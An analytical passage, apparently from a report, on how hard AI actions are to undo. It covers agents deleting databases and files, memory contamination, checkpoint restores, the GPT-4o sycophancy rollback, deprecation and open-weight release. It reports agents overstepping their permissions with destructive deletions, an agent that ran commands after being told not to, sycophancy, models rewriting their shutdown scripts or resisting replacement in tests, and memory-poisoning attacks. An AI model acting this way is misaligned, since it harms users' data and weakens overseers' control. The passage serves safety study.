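The deletion had made PocketOS's ordinary backups look unavailable. Railway's Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company also keeps "disaster backups" at another site. At the time, a customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion requested by a program took effect immediately. Railway then extended the 48-hour period to deletions requested by programs.

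Crane wrote that Railway's customers couldn't restrict tokens at all. Abdelwahab replies that they could restrict a token to a single workspace or project, though he admits that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. But apart from a login system for outside apps, none of the restrictions he lists limits a token to one kind of action, such as managing domains, so a token restricted to PocketOS's live project could probably still have deleted its database.

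### Conflicting answers about recovery

Other Railway customers received different answers about what the company could recover. In *Data recovery request for project talented-blessing*, a Railway employee told a customer that the company kept no automatic backups of volumes. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), the user antjanlaban said they had deleted the wrong volume on 13 April with the same kind of request that Crane's agent sent 11 days later. An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and didn't mention disaster backups. The thread doesn't show whether anyone looked for any.

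Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views by the time of Leib's report, which may have helped him get a better answer. If so, how hard the same deletion was to undo depended partly on who was asking.

Some people made the opposite mistake. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the user docrocket-mad had read about PocketOS and expected Railway to have a disaster backup of a business's bookings and financial records. The user was told that the safeguards that helped PocketOS didn't apply, because a command inside the database had deleted the records while the volume was still intact. The user was left trying to rebuild the data from the database's log of changes. Railway's *Point-in-Time Recovery* describes an option to return a database to any recent moment, which covers such cases, but the customer has to enable it first.

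It is unclear which deletions the 48-hour delay covers. Abdelwahab had written that all deletions now had it, and a reply to sungkhum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* confirmed that it now covered the request Crane's agent had used. But in June, in *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres* (2026), a customer who had deleted a whole project with a typed command was told that such deletions were still immediate and permanent. The change may have covered volumes but not projects, or the June answer may have been out of date.

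An organisation that ranks permissions by how hard their effects are to undo would have had trouble ranking this permission, even with the hosting company's help. The only reliable way to find out whether a deletion can be undone is to delete something unimportant and try to get it back.

### 48,218 files, September 2026

A developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted most of his project in 103 seconds. He or the site's moderators later removed the post, and the surviving details come from news reports. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* was the first of these, on 25 September. Nobody has independently confirmed how much he lost.

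InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) describes a developer working on software that analyses old stock option prices. He asked an agent to copy the files it needed into a "mirror", make corrections there, test them, and leave the originals alone. Ten similar jobs had already gone well.

For the eleventh, the agent had to rebuild the mirror. Antipov (2026) reports in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that the existing script couldn't update it, so the agent wrote a new one that would delete the old mirror first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them into the real project and deleted what it found there. Its log listed 55,550 deleted files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. The developer believes the other 48,218 were his working files.

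The agent told the developer what had happened as soon as the script finished, so the detection delay was under two minutes. The quick warning didn't help, because the script had also damaged the project's Git folder, which held its version history. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. The developer admitted that he had no up-to-date copy on another machine, and Antipov reports no recovery.

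Auto mode leaves project edits unchecked because it relies on version control to undo them, but here the version history was stored in the same place as the files, and the agent had permission to delete both.

### A professor's lecture notes, November 2026

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber pages. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports that Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law. The task required permission to change files in a folder, and that permission also allowed Claude to delete them.

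Baude got the files back through Dropbox, which keeps copies online and holds deleted files for a limited time. This backup worked without him having to foresee this particular mistake. He told the story publicly to warn others who use AI for routine tasks.

### What would have helped

| Incident | Review beforehand | Narrower permission | Separate copy | Delayed deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Perhaps, if the software had enforced it | Yes, with no access to live data | Yes, and Replit had one | Only if it covered commands inside the database |
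| PocketOS | Perhaps | Yes, if it ruled out deleting volumes | Yes, and Railway had one | Yes |
| 48,218 files | Doubtful | Yes, if the agent could write only to the mirror | Yes, but the developer had no current one | Yes, if the script had used a recycle bin |
| Lecture notes | Perhaps | Yes, if the agent had worked on copies | Yes, and Dropbox had one | Yes, and Dropbox in effect provided it |

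Review seems the least dependable of the four. Crane would have seen a request containing the word "volumeDelete" and a long identification number, with nothing to show that the number belonged to his live database. The developer with the mirror would have seen a script for deleting an old copy, which was what the job required. To spot the danger, he would have had to remember the junctions and know what the script would do to them. A trial run in an isolated copy, like those Wu and colleagues' Caper system performs, would have shown tens of thousands of deletions outside the mirror.

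Delayed deletion fits the PocketOS case especially well, because Crane noticed within ten minutes and would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion. It requires little more than two extra days of storage, but it is unsuitable when data must be deleted immediately, such as after a leak.

Narrower permissions would have prevented all four incidents, but somebody has to set the limits in advance, and limits that are too tight stop useful work. For example, an agent that couldn't change any files couldn't have renumbered Baude's pages. Giving the agent a copy of the files to work on avoids this problem.

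Separate copies saved the data in three of the four incidents and would have saved most of it in the fourth. They work even if nobody predicted how an agent would go wrong. But all four incidents were deletions, and Railway's disaster backups would not have helped if Crane's agent had published the rental firms' customer records.

### What collections of incidents can show

These four incidents are public because the people affected chose to describe them. A deletion that someone reverses in a minute rarely makes the news, and a large company may keep a serious one quiet. Three of the four ended in recovery, but the share among all such deletions could be higher or lower. All four involved Claude models, but we can't infer that other models are safer without knowing how often people use each model for this kind of work.

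Larger collections of incidents also can't show how often agents do damage, because nobody has counted the tasks in which nothing went wrong. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* gathers 188 cases in which agents did damage without any attacker, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 reports of damaged files. Cyera sells products for protecting data from AI agents, so it has an interest in making the subject seem alarming. Such collections are still useful for finding out how things go wrong, such as through tokens left in files or links that lead out of a folder.

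Anthropic's sample, by contrast, includes the ordinary calls, so it can give a rate, but it doesn't follow any action to its outcome. Combining rates with outcomes would require a record of irreversible actions that also noted which ones people later regretted.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 to guide the model's behavior, asks Claude to take special care with destructive actions. It says the moment before such an action is usually when stopping to ask a person is most likely to be worth the delay. Because waiting can slow down long tasks, it also suggests that Claude look for ways to keep working, such as making choices that people can easily see and reverse. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly asks models to limit side effects, especially ones that are hard to reverse, and to check with the user when it isn't clear that the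 user would accept them.

This amounts to ranking by undo-cost, with the model doing the ranking. It has the advantage of working for tools that nobody has classified. But the model has to recognise that an action is destructive. Crane's agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system, and the agent with the mirror apparently treated the junctions as ordinary folders. A model that makes this kind of mistake won't stop to ask. (What an agent writes afterwards is weak evidence of why it acted, since it produces the explanation only when someone asks for one.)

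More specific instructions can leave gaps. Crane's agent quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asked. Deleting a volume at a hosting company isn't a Git command, so an agent could delete the database without breaking the rule as written. Lemkin's warnings had no such gap, but his agent changed the database anyway. Crane also cites a Cursor user who typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands.

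Crane concludes that instructions to a model are only advice, and that the systems it connects to should enforce the limits. This seems right for the actions that are hardest to undo. Instructions may make a harmful deletion much less likely, but they don't make it easier to undo. An access token that can't delete volumes protects them however badly the model misjudges the situation.

Guidance also matters after an agent makes a mistake. Abdelwahab thinks agents tend to carry on when they should stop and ask for help. In August, Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* described an agent that deleted a user's home directory while trying to undo an earlier error. It had mistaken the directory for a temporary backup. An agent's attempt to reverse its own action may need more review than the original action.

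## Writes to an agent's memory

A mistaken entry in an agent's memory is often one of the easiest changes to undo if someone notices it straight away, because an employee can delete it in seconds. Once the agent has used the entry, deleting it may leave most of the damage in place.

### What agents keep

The simplest memory is a file of notes that the agent reads when it starts work. Larger systems hold thousands of short records and retrieve the few that seem most relevant to the current task. Many also have a model summarise old conversations, and some let several agents or users share one store.

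*memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026), a proposal for a standard memory format, sorts entries into facts, past events, procedures and emotional associations. For the furniture shop, "Mrs Khan lives on the third floor" is a fact, and "offer £20 when a delivery is late" is a procedure. A wrong procedure can do more damage than a wrong fact about one customer, because the agent applies it to everyone.

The model writes most of these entries itself. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes the usual process. When new messages arrive, the software retrieves related entries and shows both to the model, which uses them to write new entries. In one of the paper's runs, a model wrote 967 entries from 2,795 turns of conversation. Because the model reads old entries while writing new ones, a mistake can spread from one entry to another even if nobody repeats it.

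### A false preference found on day 30

Suppose Mrs Khan asks the shop to leave a lamp in her porch because she will be out that afternoon. The agent saves this as a lasting preference for porch deliveries. If an employee deleted the note that evening, before the agent read it again, nothing else would need fixing. But nobody notices the mistake until day 30, when Mrs Khan complains that someone has stolen a £250 chair from her porch.

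| Day | What happened | What staff must repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent saved the false preference | 1 note |
| 7, 14, 21, 28 | The agent wrote weekly summaries, reading the previous one each time | 4 summaries |
| 10 | The agent wrote a customer profile from the first summary | 1 profile |
| 12 | A second agent, which plans deliveries, read the profile and saved two notes of its own | 2 notes |
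| 13 | The second agent emailed the instruction to the courier | 1 email |
| 15, 22, 29 | The courier left goods in the porch | 3 deliveries, including the stolen chair |

Deleting the original note deals with one of the 12 things staff have to fix. The other seven entries also contain correct information, so staff have to rewrite them, which takes 70 minutes at ten minutes each. There is also the £250 for the chair and a correction to the courier. If staff miss the profile, the agent may copy the false preference from it into next week's summary. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that contamination can reappear in this way after an apparent clean-up.

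Finding the affected entries may take longer than repairing them, because staff have to check everything either agent wrote after reading one of these entries, including entries that turn out to be fine. In Ameur and colleagues' run, each turn of conversation could have influenced an average of 58 later entries, directly or through intermediate summaries.

If the agent had saved the preference in memory shared by all customers and left out Mrs Khan's name, the courier might leave other people's furniture outside too. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of problem "unintentional cross-user contamination".

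A model is also unlikely to correct a false preference by itself. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* reports tests on 20 models, which corrected false facts that conflicted with their training but did not correct false preferences. A model has good reason to doubt a note that Paris is in Spain, but it can't use its training to check where Mrs Khan wants her deliveries.

### How much survives a deletion

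In several experiments in 2026, researchers planted information in an agent's memory, deleted the source and checked what was left. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had seen a secret before it was deleted with otherwise identical agents that had never seen it. With one direct question, the researchers recovered the secret from the first group in about two thirds of cases and never from the second. The secret had survived in a summary, but these summaries were made by joining the original records together, so they were certain to contain it. Ordinary summaries might leave it out.

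Ameur and colleagues inserted 71 secrets, such as door codes, into ten long conversations, had a model write summaries and facts from them, and then deleted the messages that contained the secrets. The model had already copied 60 of the secrets exactly into its own entries. Someone with access to all the stored files could recover at least some information about 70 of the 71.

Some of those traces were in old database pages and index files that the agent no longer reads. They matter a great deal if the entry was a secret, but hardly at all if it was a false delivery preference. For a false entry, it matters more how much the agent can still retrieve. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six existing memory systems by deleting, correcting or invalidating source records. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected entries remained available to the agent.

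Deleting more entries can still leave a secret recoverable. *MemCut* (2026) tests 456 secrets that someone could also work out from other parts of a conversation. After a model had chosen and deleted ten further turns, 39% to 76% of the secrets were still recoverable. Asking the agent to forget isn't reliable either. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) found that models claimed to have forgotten information they still had.

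*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete test of false entries. The researchers ran 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. In each case, an attacker's false information reached the agent during ordinary work. It entered long-term memory in 84.2% of cases, and in 50.3% it caused the harmful result the researchers had defined, such as sending private data to the wrong company. Attacks failed most often when the agent retrieved the false entry but didn't act on it.

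The researchers then gave each agent with a false entry a general request to clean up its memory, without saying what was wrong.

| Result of the clean-up | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The agent removed or neutralised the false entry | 86.3% |
| It kept all the good entries it was supposed to keep | 62.5% |
| It did both | 56.1% |

The agents therefore failed more often by losing good entries than by keeping the bad one. Success at removing the bad entry while keeping the good ones ranged from 21% to 93% between combinations, and no memory system was consistently best, so an organisation would have to test its own. The experiments measured whether entries survived into later sessions, but not how many days they lasted. An entry in a file can stay there until someone or something removes it.

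### When the agent forgets what it has done

The shop could instead restore the agent's whole memory to its state before day 1. This would remove all eight affected entries at once, but it would also discard a month of correct ones. The agent would then have no record of what it had done that month. If it had refunded a customer on day 20 and her request was still in its inbox, it might refund her again.

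Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, explain how restoring an agent can cause a double payment:

1. The software saves a checkpoint of the agent's current state.
2. The agent creates a random reference number and pays someone $500.
3. The software crashes and restores the checkpoint, which has no record of the payment.
4. The agent makes the payment again with a new reference number.
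5. The bank uses reference numbers to spot repeats, so it treats this as a new payment and sends another $500.

The bank's check relies on a program repeating exactly the same request. A language model writes a new request each time and may change details such as the reference number. Zheng and colleagues tested this with a simulated bank and one model. Duplicate payments occurred in all ten trials with a restoration and in none of the ten without one. They had placed the checkpoint just before the payment, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use. They also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found reports of related problems in all of them, including repeated emails and charges.

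Restoring an agent can also bring back a single-use approval it has already used. If a manager had allowed the agent to delete one customer's data, the restored agent might use the same approval to delete another customer's. Reusing an approval worked in both attempts when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, and failed when the server kept its own list of used approvals.

Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible actions outside the state that gets restored. When a restored agent tries to act, a second model compares the request with the log. If the request means the same thing as a logged action, the system returns the original result without acting again. If they differ in substance, for example in who gets the money, the system blocks the request until there is an explicit decision to start a new branch of work. If the agent is about to reuse an approval,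 the system tells it that the approval has already been used.

Zheng and colleagues hadn't built this system when they described it, and they acknowledge that the second model could make mistakes. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) later measured how five frameworks behave after a restart and provided a working fix of the same general kind.

The shop might not need a second model for refunds. Its refund tool could build the reference number from the order number and the item, so a repeated refund would have the same reference and the payment company would reject it. Duplicate emails are harder to catch, because two messages to the same customer may both be legitimate. The agent would at least need to read a log of sent messages before it resumed work.

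### Making writes cheaper to undo

Reviewing every write would take too long. A person who spent 16 seconds on each of the 967 entries in Ameur and colleagues' run, which covered five conversations, would need more than four hours. At about that speed, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers caught fewer than half of the bad requests they saw.

Automated checks are faster, but they can use only the information available when the agent writes the entry. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,227 cases. Checks at the time of writing stopped many entries that were harmful on their own, but were much worse at stopping entries that became harmful only in combination with others or in a particular later situation. The note about Mrs Khan's porch would probably pass too, because it looks like a normal preference.

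Recording where each entry came from, known as its provenance, makes a mistake easier to trace. Munirathinam planted 30 bad entries in a memory store and compared seven ways of cleaning it up. The score combined how many bad entries were removed, how many good ones were kept and whether the bad ones returned. Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64 out of 1, while a method that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036. Munirathinam designed both the format and the test, so these results need independent confirmation. When an entry from a trusted source was correct except for a false statement, no automatic method could remove that statement without also losing the correct part.

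Mrs Khan is a trusted source, so deleting by source would miss her porch note. The shop would need links from each entry to the entries the agent read while writing it. Zhao and colleagues use such links to withdraw every affected entry first, then rebuild what they can from sources that are still valid. No affected entry stayed in use, but the design guarantees this if the links are complete. In one of their two benchmarks, the system could rebuild 45% of the repairable entries after a correction but only 22% after a deletion, so staff should correct the false preference if they can, rather than just delete it.

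Links do less to help an agent notice a mistake. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) reports that models that can check only a few sources often rely on outdated entries without following their links.

How much text the model sees at once also matters. Ameur and colleagues protect deleted information by encrypting each entry with a key that depends on the keys of everything the model saw while writing it. Destroying one message's key makes every entry that might reflect that message unreadable, even in backups. None of the 71 secrets was recoverable under this scheme, but many harmless entries became unreadable too. If people delete a random share *p* of all turns, the chance that an entry based on *f* turns survives is about

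$$(1-p)^f$$

When *p* is 1%, an entry based on four turns has a 96% chance of surviving, and one based on 100 turns has a 37% chance. In the experiment, deleting 1% of turns removed 73% of entries when the model summarised whole sessions and also read older summaries. It removed only 3.8% when the model wrote from four turns at a time. The model also answered questions better with the four-turn method, even before any deletion, so in this case making the memory easier to undo didn't make it worse.

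Expiry dates can stop a mistake before it spreads. If the porch note had expired after the lamp arrived, the agent could not have copied it into its first summary. But the date has to stay with the information. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a document gives a payment procedure that is valid until 30 June. The agent saves the procedure without the date, and in July it pays an invoice into an obsolete account. Some systems rank old entries lower, but *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that the agent can still retrieve them with the right query.

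A versioned store keeps the old text when an entry changes. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that normally leaves outdated versions out of searches but keeps them for auditing. Keeping old versions makes a bad correction easy to reverse, but it is the wrong choice for a leaked password, which would stay in the history.

Quarantine holds a new entry back until someone approves it or more evidence arrives. In Munirathinam's format, the agent can't retrieve a quarantined entry, so rejecting it leaves almost nothing to undo. But the agent also can't use correct entries while they are quarantined. If Mrs Khan really had changed her delivery preference, her next delivery could go to the wrong place during a long quarantine.

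### Which writes to review

Suppose a delivery note has a 1% chance of being wrong, and a mistake would cost £20 to fix. A perfect review is then worth only 20p. If the same mistake were in a standing instruction that the agent applied to 3,000 customers, a perfect review would be worth £600. The shop should therefore let the agent save most private notes without review, but check changes to its standing instructions and to any store that several customers or agents share.

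Reusable skills, which are saved instructions for doing a task, need particular care. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) compared attacks that hide in the current conversation, in memory and in skills, and found skills the most vulnerable. An entry about a single supplier can also deserve review if it changes where the shop sends money, because one wrong account number may cost more than hundreds of wrong delivery notes.

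The shop can enforce this by letting the agent write private notes but only propose changes to instructions and shared entries. If there are five proposals a week, the manager has time to read each one alongside the conversation it came from, and would see that Mrs Khan was talking about one lamp. The same check should apply when an agent copies an old private note into a shared store, since the note may have gone unreviewed when it affected only one customer.

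## Weight updates and model releases

How hard a weight update is to undo depends on whether anyone kept a version from before the problem began, and on what the model did before it was replaced. If a furniture shop's fine-tuned model starts promising refunds to everyone who complains, an engineer can load last month's weights to stop it, but customers who already have a promise in writing will still expect their money.

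### What an update changes

Developers change a model's weights by training it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this. Engineers first train the model on good answers written by people or other models. Then they have it answer prompts, score the answers, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores combine several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether users like it.

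Training adjusts a huge number of weights by small amounts, and no single weight contains the rule "promise refunds to angry customers". An engineer therefore can't find the rule and delete it, as she could with an entry in an agent's memory. But if she kept a copy of the old weights, she can switch back to them without knowing what the update changed. A copy of a model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which fits on an inexpensive disk.

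After a bad update, a developer may have three things to undo:

- The file in service. Loading the old weights restores it exactly, though the developer also loses whatever the update improved.
- The behaviour the model learned. This disappears with the new file if an earlier version was free of it. If every saved version has the fault, the developer has to train it out, which often works badly.
- The effects on users. People may have acted on the model's answers, and no change to the weights can reverse that.

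A developer who considers only the file will rank nearly every update as easy to undo, even a move to a new base model. In Buhai's model, such a move is harder to reverse than a patch.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, to improve its default personality. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI found that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

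The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favor answers that agree with the user. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

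OpenAI reviewed the update in four ways before releasing it:

1. It ran automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, and of personality. The results generally looked good.
2. Experienced staff spent time talking to the model. Some were concerned about its tone, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.
3. It ran safety tests, which mostly covered harm by malicious users and answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide.
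4. It gave the model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. They seemed to like it.

None of these tests measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers despite the unease of a few testers, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial with users was a small staged rollout, but it was unlikely to detect the problem because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that had helped to cause it.

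| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Started releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was misbehaving, and changed its system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |

A system prompt is the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. Changing it quickly reduced much of the harm, while the rollback took longer because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults. The rollback ended about five days after the release began, and detecting the problem took about three of those days.

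The recovery was very quick, but a huge number of people were exposed. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one in 100,000 of them had followed harmful advice from the new version, that would be 5,000 people, though nobody knows the real number. The update resembles the retailer's checkout setting, which was easy to switch back but did nearly all its damage before anyone noticed.

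*The User Is Always… a Genius!* gives an example of what the rollback couldn't repair. To test ChatGPT, a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which ChatGPT supplied. Someone who really was ill could have asked the same thing. Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions contacting people who had received such answers. If ChatGPT had saved notes from those conversations in its memory, restoring the old weights wouldn't have removed the notes.

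The restored version had some of the same fault. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes GPT-4o in general as known for its people-pleasing style. A rollback can only return users to the previous version, with whatever faults it had.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. It also concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". This seems right for a service of that size, because even a subtle change in tone reaches hundreds of millions of people within two days.

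### Taking a model away

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for the model back. Some had become attached to it. OpenAI (2026) explained that others needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to a new model.

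The quick return shows that withdrawing a model can be easy to undo, as long as the developer still has the weights and the computers to run them. Undoing it gets harder with time, as users rewrite their prompts and get used to the replacement, and the developer uses the computers for newer models. By the time OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for the second time, on 13 February 2026, it had built some of what people liked about the model into GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

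Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That could be hundreds of thousands of people on a service as large as ChatGPT, and the figure may understate demand because OpenAI had brought the model back only for paying subscribers. The company announced the second retirement just 15 days in advance.

A supplier can also withdraw a model that other businesses have built on. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that the remaining main versions of GPT-4o would stop answering requests from other companies' software on 14 January 2027. This is three months' notice, although on the same page OpenAI promises at least six for generally available models unless safety or legal compliance requires less. Some customers may be able to keep a model running for longer by paying for dedicated computers.

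When a base model shuts down, any version that a customer has fine-tuned from it shuts down too. Suppose the furniture shop fine-tuned GPT-4o on its correspondence and later moved to GPT-6. If the new model turned out worse in December 2026, the shop could go back to its fine-tuned model. In February 2027 it couldn't, because OpenAI would have shut that model down on a date of its own choosing. The shop also couldn't repeat the training on a newer model through the same service, which stops accepting new fine-tuning jobs on 6 January, even from existing customers.

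量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) describes a continuing campaign by some of GPT-4o's admirers. One of them, BlueBeba, posted a proposal in October asking OpenAI to publish the model's weights, which he compares to keeping a finished dish without asking for the recipe. OpenAI would no longer have to run the model, and nobody could take it away from its users again, even if it proved harmful.

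### Preserving retired models

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic made a more modest promise to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models it uses significantly in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It wants to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors".

Storing a model costs almost nothing compared with running it, and researchers may later want to study it. But Anthropic's promise to store its models doesn't guarantee that anyone outside the company will be able to use them. Anthropic retires models because the cost of keeping them available rises roughly in proportion to how many it serves. Using a stored model also requires software and hardware that can still run its files.

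Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its website and, on request, to developers, as *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains. Anthropic hasn't promised to do the same for other models.

Anthropic gives two other reasons for taking retirement seriously. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models behaved badly when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. More speculatively, models might also have interests that retirement affects. Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, argues that older Claude models in particular are strongly averse to retirement, and objects to how the labs have handled it. If a model's aversion matters morally, storing its weights can at best partly make up for retiring it.

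### Weights that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download. The developer can later stop offering the file, but can't delete other people's copies. In July 2025, OpenAI delayed its first open-weight model in years, and its researcher Aidan Clark explained, "This one can't be deprecated" (The Decoder, 2025). Chief executive Sam Altman gave the same reason, according to Gizmodo.

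Constantin (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* how the US government had Anthropic's most powerful public model switched off worldwide in June 2026. This was possible because the model was hosted. No government could do the same to a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

Publishing weights also removes safeguards that are part of the service rather than the model, such as filters on what it may answer. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports a test by the safety organisation Concordia AI in which a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's safeguards and 12% with them. Users can also train away safeguards inside the model. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the Centre for Future Generations found thousands of versions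 with their safeguards deliberately removed.

Open release is therefore the clearest irreversible change a developer can make to a model, but it doesn't necessarily do much harm. If an equally capable model is already available, a criminal gains little from another. What matters is the marginal risk, or how much the new release adds to existing dangers, so publishing a weak model is permanent but unimportant, much like the wasted account number.

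The argument gets less convincing as models approach the frontier. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If a developer publishes a model six months before anyone else would have published its equal, the release is permanent, but most of the added harm falls within those six months, when attackers have a tool they would otherwise have lacked. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much defenders can fix in that time. They might patch a browser within weeks, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that defences against an engineered virus would take years.

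The marginal risk of releasing a model depends on the baseline it is compared with. If ten developers in turn each publish a model 5% more capable than the best one available, each release looks like a small step, but together they raise capability by 63%. Comparing each release with a fixed baseline, such as the best open model from a year earlier, would reveal the cumulative increase.

In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, Amodei opposes banning open weights as a category and calls for mandatory safety tests on all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He was responding to *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter that many technology companies signed that month. One of its arguments, quoted in Willison (2026), is that closed models can also be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". This is true, but a company that discovers misuse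 of a hosted model can still block the user or withdraw the model. Both sides have commercial interests, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and many of the signatories benefit from open ones.

### Releasing weights in stages

A developer can't publish a model's weights on a trial basis, but can learn a good deal by testing the model first. OpenAI used the delay in 2025 for further safety tests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company described training the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, to see what a determined attacker might achieve. The resulting model was still less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3, and added at most a little to what existing open models could do in biology. OpenAI published the weights in August 2025.

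Thinking Machines, a company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released the weights of two models in July 2026. It released the weights of the larger model, Inkling, immediately. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company first offered a preview of the other, Inkling-Small, and planned to release its weights after testing.

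Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains the company's decision to publish the weights of its Inkling models. The company ran its own tests, had four outside organisations examine the models, and fine-tuned them to bring out their worst capabilities. It concluded that publication was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. For more capable models, the paper suggests starting with monitored access, then allowing fine-tuning on the developer's own computers, then giving access to vetted defenders before publication, with each expansion made only when the evidence supports it. Every stage before publication is reversible in that the developer can still cut off future access.

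On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy that separates the decision to offer a model as a hosted service from the decision to release its weights. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) describes three tiers, which DeepSeek assigns separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

| Tier | The model's capability in that area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
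|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The applicable safety assessments |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis, strict safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | The same approval, and a documented margin between the remaining risk and the company's red lines |

DeepSeek tests models intended for open release without the filters that protect its hosted service, which is sensible because downloaders won't have them. The tiers tie the amount of review to an irreversible step and its marginal risk. A model's tier also depends on what competitors have released, so a model in L2 today might be in L1 next month if a rival publishes something stronger. The committee has at least seven members, drawn from the company's own teams, with outside experts invited when necessary.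 It is too early to know whether it will ever refuse a release that the business wants.

A thief can release a model's weights as irreversibly as a developer can, but without any review. In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about two weeks someone had posted them online. A RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), lists 38 ways to steal weights. Letting an employee or agent copy the weights of an unreleased model should therefore rank as high as publishing them.

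### When no clean version exists

Suppose the furniture shop fine-tuned its model in January, March and June, then discovered in July that the January examples contained customers' door codes. The only clean version is from December. Going back to it would discard everything the model has learned since, so the engineer would have to delete the codes from the examples and repeat all three rounds. This is tedious but possible if the shop kept the training data as well as the weights.

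If the supplier's original training included something unwanted, there may be no earlier version without it. The supplier would then have to train a new model from scratch, which can cost many millions of pounds for a large model. Machine unlearning is an attempt to avoid this by further training an existing model to remove particular knowledge and keep the rest.

Unlearning often hides a model's knowledge instead of removing it. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They applied unlearning to a set of facts, then retrained the model on some of them and asked about the others. Knowing the first group didn't help in guessing the second, so any improvement had to come from knowledge still in the weights. For facts from the model's original training, retraining recovered 88% of the accuracy the model had before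 unlearning.

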